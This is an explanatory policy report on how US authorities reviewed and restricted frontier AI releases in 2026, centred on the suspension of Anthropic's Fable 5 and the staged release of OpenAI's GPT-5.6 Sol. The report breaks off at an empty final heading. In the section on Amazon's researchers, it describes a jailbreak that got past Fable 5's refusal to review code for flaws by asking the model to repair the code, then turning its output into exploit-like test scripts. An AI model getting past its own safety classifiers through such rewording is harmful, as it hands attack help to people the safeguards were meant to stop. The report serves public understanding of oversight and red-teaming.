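# Withholding Test Prompts and Mitigation Plans When a Government Reviews an AI Release

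## What is a government-triggered release review, and what records does it leave?

A release review is an examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, by a government or on its behalf, that can delay, restrict, stop or clear the model's release. Such reviews drew wide attention in the United States in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to cut off foreign users from its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI, a rival developer, launched a new model only to a small group of approved organisations.

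Outsiders have seen little of the paperwork behind either step. The case for keeping it private depends on the kind of document, because a prompt that gets a model to write attack code is dangerous in itself, but a rule about which models the government examines may not be.

### The basic terms

The models at issue are frontier models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration's approach, defines these as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones have arrived.

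Developers fit such models with safeguards, which are measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Some are part of the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from it, such as account monitoring or a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises, the government was worried about a possible jailbreak in June. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix the faults.

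Test prompts are the inputs that testers give a model. Testers can use them to find out what the model is capable of or whether its safeguards work. For example, a tester might paste in some program code and ask for a working attack on it. The reply shows whether the model can write the attack if the developer has removed the safeguards, and whether the safeguards block the request if they are on. A model that can write the attack can still be fit to release if its safeguards work, and a weak safeguard matters much less on a model that couldn't write the attack anyway.

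A mitigation plan is a developer's account of its safeguards, the weaknesses that remain and how it will respond to failures. The public usually gets a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model.

### How a review starts

A developer can volunteer for review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024 and have since been renegotiated to fit the current administration's priorities, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some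 on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

NIST named none of the tested models in that announcement and gave no results. The older agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST's announcement also doesn't mention any power for CAISI to hold a model back. A CAISI test therefore becomes a full release review only when someone who can stop or narrow a release, either the developer or a department with legal authority, acts on the findings.

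A government can also ask for a staged release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. Or it can order a suspension after release, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

These routes leave different records. A testing agreement produces a contract and, presumably, reports. A request may not produce any document. An order produces something in writing, though the public may not get to read it.

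### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In Section 3, which covers frontier models, he gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days to build a testing process and a framework for using it. They were the secretary of the Treasury; the secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service; and the secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

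The testing process is a classified benchmark of how well a model performs advanced cyber tasks. Officials use it to set a threshold, and a model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order gives no other definition of the term. It concerns only cyber capabilities, so as worded it would not cover a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but had only ordinary hacking skill.

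The order is a little unclear about who decides. The secretaries are to develop the process and determine the threshold, but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the War Department. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official would then write the standard and apply it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. Since the order names nobody else to designate models, Liu is probably right about how it will work in practice.

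The framework is the voluntary part. Under it a developer would be able to:

- ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

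The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to other trusted partners, and the word "other" implies that the government counts as one of them. Several accounts shorten the clause to 30 days before release, which sounds like release to the public. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and everyone else's. A developer could in principle release the model publicly the day after its partners got it, or limit it to them for months at the government's urging. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed the government 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary that calls the cut to 30 a compromise between the administration's security and anti-regulation camps.

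CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finished the framework in August but had not released it.

Section 2 of the order separately provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury. Its job is to coordinate government and industry scanning for software flaws, find and confirm flaws, decide which ones need patches first, and distribute the patches. The clearinghouse does not review models, but it matters to a review because a capable model under test may find flaws in software that people are using, and a record of those flaws is sensitive until they are patched. The president set a deadline of 2 July. A week after that date, the Congressional Research Service was still unsure how the government would pay for the clearinghouse, because the Treasury had made no specific request for it in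 the 2027 budget.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office behind one of the titles above. Its director is consulted on the clearinghouse, the benchmark and the designation of models, so the office is involved in nearly every part of the process. The order does not name CAISI, and the Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is only consulted. This seems inconsistent with NIST's statement, four weeks earlier, that CAISI was industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The order also shifts the main role from a civilian measurement institute to an intelligence agency, and the two have very different publishing practices. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, has no role under the order and works with developers by agreement.

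### What is voluntary, and what stands behind it

Formally, all review under section 3 is voluntary. Under a clause at the end, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The president conceded little by including this clause because, as a commentary in Just Security argues, he could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute, and the order invokes none.

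A later clause is more important, though it looks like boilerplate. Under it, nothing in the order impairs the authority that the law already grants to a department or agency. Commerce had, or believed it had, such authority in export control.

On 12 June it used an "is informed" letter. An agency that wants to impose a new rule must normally publish a proposal and take comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that with an "is informed" letter, Commerce's export bureau can tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a given export, with immediate effect and no rulemaking. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rulemaking would have left a public file containing a proposal and objections, whereas a letter goes to one recipient in confidence.

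Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

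Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

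The government's best reply is probably that access over time becomes something like possession, because users can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay also has a decent response to this. The "deemed export" rule treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but it leaves out finished programs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

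An Anthropic customer sued over the letter on 23 June. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's text was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face and applied most clearly to control of the weights, which ordinary users never receive. On these arguments, the power looks fairly solid for a developer's foreign engineers but shaky for its foreign customers. Still, a developer that receives such a letter must obey it or risk penalties while a court decides, and Anthropic withdrew both models within hours.

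This is why Conner calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI agreed to its staged release exactly two weeks after Commerce's action against Anthropic showed what the department could do to a developer. The timing fits his view but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Conner also allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Still, a company deciding whether to take part now has to consider what might happen if it declines.

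### Six layers of records

A review can leave six kinds of record. Different people hold them, and the reasons for wanting to see them differ too.

| Layer | What it contains | Who holds it | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Threshold for coverage, time limits, criteria for decisions and for partners | The White House and the agencies that wrote them | Developers, Congress, courts |
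| Test prompts | Inputs to the model and the method of scoring | Whoever wrote the test: an agency, the developer or an outside tester | Other testers who want to repeat it; the developer, to fix a fault |
| Results | Scores, transcripts, successful jailbreaks | The testers and, as a rule, the developer | Customers, researchers, allied governments |
| Mitigation plan | Safeguards, remaining weaknesses, response to failures | The developer, and a reviewing agency that has received a copy | Reviewers, trusted partners, independent auditors |
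| Decision and reasons | What the government asked for or ordered, on what legal and factual grounds | The deciding agency and the developer | Affected customers, courts, Congress, rival developers |
| Access list | Who may use the model early, and on what terms | The government and the developer | Organisations left off the list, and the public |

A government can publish its rules while keeping its test prompts secret, though people often argue about the two as one secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American export rules have for decades included public figures for encryption strength or computing performance, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's own assessment methods stayed classified. The order would allow the same split for AI, because it applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process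 and does not require the resulting threshold to be secret. Some developers currently know more than others. The White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, while a smaller developer that was not in those talks has to ask.

To interpret a test result, a reader needs to know which version of the model was tested. A frightening score from a model without safeguards and a reassuring one from the finished product can both be accurate, and a reader who sees only one will get the wrong idea. Under the order, officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Officials decide whether researchers receive anything, because the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

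Mitigation plans begin as the developer's property, and each further copy carries some risk. The Congressional Research Service says companies in the framework may face probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results, and it warns that a federal store of such material could itself attract attackers. The order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that several developers agreed, under a separate accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of 2026. This may create more copies, since an auditor can hardly judge safeguards without reading about them.

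The public can see the effect of a government order without knowing the reasons for it, as when Fable 5 became unavailable in June. A customer who wants to challenge such an order, or a competitor who wants to avoid one, needs to know which legal power the agency used and what facts were supposed to justify using it. An agency could disclose the legal power without revealing anything dangerous. The facts are harder to disclose because they may consist of test results or the jailbreak itself.

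Of the six records, the access list contains the least technical detail but could reveal the most about favouritism. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a White House that accepts one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the other's. He reports no such case, but the order has no selection criteria that would rule it out. In the order, the president also asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. However, there is no published standard for how a hospital can qualify for the list.

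## What was published when the US government suspended Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted both three days later. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which has heavy safeguards, to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the models to find and fix flaws in important software.

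Officials said little about the case on the record. Most of the technical information comes from posts by Anthropic, the company whose models the government had suspended.

### From release to return

Testers from the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous cyber help, but warned that somebody probably would in time. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic also said UK AISI had made some progress toward a universal jailbreak in early testing, which Anthropic left out of its statement.

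On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, whose cloud business offers Anthropic's models, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* collects the press reports on what happened next. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether the researchers ran their tests for the government or for Amazon's own reasons.

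The two sides give different accounts of the following day. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to do so, and that nobody had told it of a national security threat beforehand. Both accounts could be true if a long technical argument ended in a short ultimatum.

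The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, is based on a copy of the letter. According to the story, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that until further notice it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

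After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes at some length. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, and he dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in the letter's annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

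Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on whether to add more. This is slightly odd, because no publicly known order required the company to consult the government after the controls were lifted. Presumably it had agreed to do so during the talks, or thought it prudent.

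### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic published its account of the finding in *Redeploying Fable 5* on 30 June 2026. According to the post, Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic privately shared the research paper, gives a fuller description in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when the researchers asked for that instead. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual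 steps.

Moussouris doesn't think this counts as bypassing a safeguard. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considers help with this the most valuable thing an AI model can offer them. She thinks the model did a legitimate job that its safeguards had clumsily blocked when the researchers worded the request differently.

Anthropic agrees that the work was routine and defensive, but calls the method a bypass because of how it sets its classifiers. A classifier that blocked only plainly dangerous requests would miss some of them, so Anthropic also blocks ambiguous requests, which either an attacker or a defender might make. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A user can therefore bypass the classifier without getting anything dangerous,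 and Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category.

That seems a little generous to Fable 5. Anthropic's example of an ambiguous request is a request to find security vulnerabilities, which is what the model ended up doing for Amazon. Anthropic does allow that a minor jailbreak sometimes reaches ambiguous requests, so its classification is not inconsistent. Still, an official reading the same description could reasonably say that the method got past the margin and into the part that the classifier exists to protect.

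The published accounts also differ on how serious the vulnerabilities were. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, describes a bypass that unlocked abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. Moussouris's description fits Anthropic's better, since a flaw that a researcher planted in test code threatens nobody. She mentions test scripts but no exploit, though a test script may itself be an exploit, because checking a repair often requires trying the attack.

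Moussouris is the best outside source on the paper, though Anthropic picked her. She told The Atlantic that the company is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she has no obvious allegiance to either side.

### The reasons officials gave

Reporters who saw the letter of 12 June gave accounts of it that seem to conflict. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald said he acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The accounts probably differ because he had to mention this risk to invoke the military-intelligence regulation but offered no facts to show that it was real in this case. The Harvard Law Review essay similarly objects that he never explained which military-intelligence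 uses the models would serve.

Officials gave other reasons anonymously. One senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), published by Fox Business. Axios also reported the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. This complaint about the company's behavior differs from the legal ground in the letter, which is about who might get access to the model.

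Semafor reported that officials thought a group linked to China might already have used the method that Amazon found. That suspicion would fit the legal ground much better and, if they were right, would also explain the hurry. But Semafor could not establish how officials had reached this conclusion. Anthropic disputed it, saying that White House officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations and that the company blocks use of its products from inside China. Outsiders can't tell whether the suspicion is baseless or the strongest reason for the order.

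David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote under his own name that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue, after which the government would lift the control and Fable could return to general release.

When the controls ended, Lutnick explained the decision in a single sentence on X, quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government". Fortune (2026) took this to mean alignment between the model and US interests, but the wording suggests that government agencies now agreed with each other. Lutnick did not say what had been wrong with the model or what had fixed it.

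Anthropic complained from the start that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered "only" verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak. In the same statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, so by that evening it probably knew what the finding was. But it had no written account of the government's reasoning, so it couldn't be sure that the Amazon report was the whole case. If officials were also relying on something else, such as the suspicion about China, Anthropic's technical rebuttal answers only part of their reasoning.

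### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's rebuttal relies mainly on a comparison with less capable models. The company reports that it tried the tasks in the Amazon report on such models, and that many could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It names its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. For the single exploit demonstration, it says that every model it tested could produce the same result. Those were the same three models plus Claude Haiku 4.5 (the smallest Claude model tested), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

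The wording differs slightly between the two results, with "many" models finding the vulnerabilities and "every" model reproducing the exploit, so perhaps some of the weaker models missed some of the flaws.

If the comparison is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, because another model could have immediately given them the same help that Fable 5 gave Amazon's researchers. Anthropic added that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have similar narrow holes.

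However, the comparison doesn't fully answer the worry officials probably had. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The two products differ in their safeguards, which Amazon's researchers bypassed on tasks easy enough for Haiku. Officials would want to know whether the same method works on difficult code, where only a model of Mythos's ability would succeed, because a model that agrees to repair a very obscure flaw has to find it first.

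Easy tasks can't settle this, because every model passes them. A tester would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models miss and see whether Fable 5's classifiers intervened. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos. It may have based that claim on such a test, but the results it describes in the post all concern the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

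Anthropic's post also left out the details needed to repeat the comparison. It did not say how many attempts each model had, or whether the models had to search a whole codebase or got a hint about where to look. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries and one that finds it every time could both count as able to find it.

The comparison may still be right. Moussouris, who had read the paper, also thought that almost all of the capabilities in question were available elsewhere. The press coverage adds less support than its volume might suggest. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeats the model results and cites Anthropic as its source. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an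 open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. But Moussouris says that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so their signatures are evidence of how much defenders value the models, but little evidence of what Amazon found.

### The repair and its cost

Although Anthropic thought the finding minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5 to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

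The 99% figure comes from Anthropic alone and covers only one jailbreak technique. The company did not publish the number of attempts behind the figure or say how far they varied from Amazon's original wording.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If that is right, the arrangement is strange. Opus 4.8's own safeguards may refuse some of these requests, but otherwise the repair sends them to a model that can also carry them out. The repair would still have some value if the method worked on harder targets, where Opus 4.8 would fail and Fable 5 might succeed. For the tasks Amazon tried, the gain in safety seems small.

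Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It promised to refine the classifier but gave no figure for these false alarms. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the return, some users were complaining that coding had become more restricted and that Fable 5 would not answer basic questions in biology. The coding complaints are what one would expect from the new classifier, but the biology complaints probably have another cause, because the Amazon finding had nothing to do with biology.

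Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure, if accurate, is evidence against her first claim. The model does seem to have become worse for defenders, but how much worse depends on the rate of false alarms. Blocking one harmless debugging request in ten thousand would be a nuisance, while blocking one in twenty would be a serious loss to the people the model was supposed to help.

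Anthropic also says that the government's own testers, researchers at CAISI, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's wording, and there is no public test report to compare it with. Commerce's known statements don't include a judgement on how hard the safeguards are to beat. In his letter of 26 June, as Axios quotes it, Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he was clearing Mythos 5 for a list of partners. In his post of 30 June, he said that the department had approved Fable 5.

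Surprisingly, the reported verdict covers the old safeguards. If the government's testers thought those were extraordinarily strong, it is harder to understand why one narrow bypass justified a worldwide order. CAISI may have formed its view only after the order. Or its researchers may have meant that the safeguards were strong compared with other developers', in which case they could still have a hole that worried someone else in the government. CAISI could clear this up in one paragraph without including a prompt.

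### Which records came out

| Layer | What reached the public | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The legal provisions that Lutnick cited | Any technical standard for suspending or clearing a model |
| Test prompts | Two short requests from Amazon's tests | The rest of Amazon's method, and the prompts behind Anthropic's and CAISI's tests |
| Results | Summaries by Anthropic and Moussouris | The Amazon report, test transcripts and CAISI's findings |
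| Mitigation plan | Anthropic's description of its new classifier and its commitments | Any written plan, if there is one |
| Decision and reasons | The first letter, quotations from the second, and Lutnick's post | The facts that officials relied on |
| Access list | The kind of organisation on it | The annex of names |

The directive is public because the press published it. A US official had confirmed by 13 June that Commerce sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Lawyers could then check the order against the regulations, and most of the detailed legal criticism of the order depends on that text. Since Lutnick had put no details of the bypass in the letter, it is difficult to say what keeping the letter confidential protected.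 Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported the second letter. The notice that ended the controls is known from Lutnick's post and from Anthropic's announcement that it had received the notice.

Amazon's report, by contrast, appears to have stayed private. Amazon, the government and Anthropic had it, and Anthropic shared it with Moussouris, who believed in June that she was the only outside expert to have read it. The Atlantic calls the document she saw the White House's report, but it describes the same tests. Anthropic's post, the coverage of Fable 5's return and the later complaints from Congress all describe the finding without quoting the document. Software companies often hold back vulnerability reports because people are still running the unpatched software, but that reason is weak here if the flaws were publicly catalogued or planted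 in test code.

A little of Amazon's prompting is public. Moussouris quoted the request that Fable 5 refused and the one that it accepted. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, takes its headline from the second. Neither request seems sensitive. The code samples and the manual steps that turned the model's answers into working scripts are known only in outline. Anthropic's post does not include the prompts that the company used to compare models and arrive at its 99% figure, and CAISI's prompts are not public either. Amazon's prompts are therefore the best known of the three sets, but a sceptic would need Anthropic's to check the company's claims.

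Anthropic said that the approved organisations on the access list operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. They are named in Annex A to the second letter. Axios saw the letter but did not publish the names.

The government published no rules for the review, and there may have been none. The framework under the June executive order was still in preparation, and the export regulations that Lutnick used do not specify how capable a model must be, or how weak its safeguards, before Commerce steps in. In a letter of 18 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked him for the criteria. They also asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, the date on which officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether other public models had the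 same capability. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, so danger to the public was not a good reason to refuse.

The mitigation plan is the hardest record to establish because nobody outside the talks can say whether one exists. Anthropic's post covers much of what a plan would contain, including the new classifier, round-the-clock monitoring of the channels through which people report jailbreaks, and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. The company also promises to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. This is a public summary of what Anthropic intends to do, and it doesn't show what weaknesses the government knew about and accepted when it let Fable 5 return.

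In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but, as Axios notes, he did not elaborate. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the new safeguards as part of an agreement with the government, though it quotes no text. The agreement could be a signed document or an understanding between people who had been meeting for two weeks. A licence application would have been a natural place for a written plan, and Lutnick's first letter set out how Anthropic should apply. But he later removed the licence requirement, so there may never have been an application.

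Outsiders have since tried to obtain the paperwork. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, asked a federal court to cancel the order. Such a case can force an agency to explain its decision, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with less to decide. On 7 August, the advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) requested records on the oversight of frontier models from Commerce's export bureau and other agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on 1 September.

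Such requests can only produce what somebody wrote down. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) seem to have had this in mind on 3 August, when they complained to the administration that Commerce and Anthropic had settled the matter "outside of public view". They asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer, "formally or informally", to modify a model, and how officials record the changes they ask for. If officials and engineers agreed on the changes to Fable 5 in conversation, Anthropic's post may be the closest thing to a mitigation plan that anyone will find.

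## What does the public learn when a model is reviewed before release?

Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5 when customers were already using it. Officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, and OpenAI did not offer the model to the general public until they had finished. OpenAI published a great deal about the model, but the government published none of its tests, results or reasons, even though it was not working in an emergency.

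### From request to approval

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June 2026 that the government wanted the company to give the model to a short list of trusted partners first. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

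OpenAI announced the preview two days later in gentler language. Its launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the process to Fortune as the company sharing names and the government giving feedback. But it also reports that customers needed government clearance before they got access, so the feedback was in effect a decision.

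Officials approved roughly 20 partners individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not name them. The company said it had agreed to the arrangement because it was the best route to a broad release within weeks, but that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default".

The general release came on 9 July, after 13 days. Quartz reports that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Altman said the approval process involved Lutnick, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. He called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers flagged concerns and OpenAI resolved them. This is the fullest on-the-record account of the approval, but it leaves out what the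 concerns were.

### What OpenAI published about Sol

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on the day of the general release, replacing a shorter card from the preview. Its main finding on cyber risk is that Sol rates "High" under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the higher level, "Critical", if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal.

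To rule out Critical, OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and let it search for flaws for several days at a time. A crash counted only as a lead. For stronger credit, Sol had to produce reproducible evidence that an independent system could confirm. It found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never built a complete working attack. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle was judging which leads were worth pursuing.

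This is useful evidence, and a reader can see how OpenAI got from the test to the rating. But the company describes the computing power only as "high" and doesn't say how many campaigns it ran. UK AISI has found that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing power changes its measured ability. So an outsider can't judge how close Sol came to Critical, or whether an attacker who could buy more computing power could get it there.

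OpenAI also reports running more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks, measured in hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. One A100 would need about 80 years to do that much work. Even a search this long can miss a serious jailbreak. For a release decision, it matters more how many jailbreaks the search found and how many still worked after the repairs.

The results from outside testers are easier to interpret. Irregular, a private security lab, tested whether Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, and Irregular rated it equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, the previous model. One of the new flaws it found let users with read-only access change and delete data in a widely used database system, which OpenAI did not name.

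UK AISI found a larger improvement. Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and it already had access. OpenAI's headline finding is that Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. Both findings can be true, but UK AISI's is probably more relevant to a small business with poor security.

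UK AISI also gave the models expert-level puzzles that required breaking into software to retrieve a hidden string. Sol scored 95.0%, plus or minus 9.8 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%, plus or minus 11.6. The margins overlap, so this is weak evidence of progress. The Decoder had reported a lower UK AISI expert-level result for GPT-5.5, 71.4%. UK AISI may have changed the tasks or allowed more computing power, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its short summary of the British tests.

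One change between the two cards may reflect a request from the government's reviewers. OpenAI opened the June preview card with five main points, which thezvi lists in *GPT-5.6*. The July card has six, and the new one describes a more conservative approach to safeguards. OpenAI says there that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its previous models, and it offers users an easy way to retry a blocked request on a weaker model. However, OpenAI presents this approach as its own caution about attackers who adapt, and it could have made the change without prompting from Washington.

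### The missing government results

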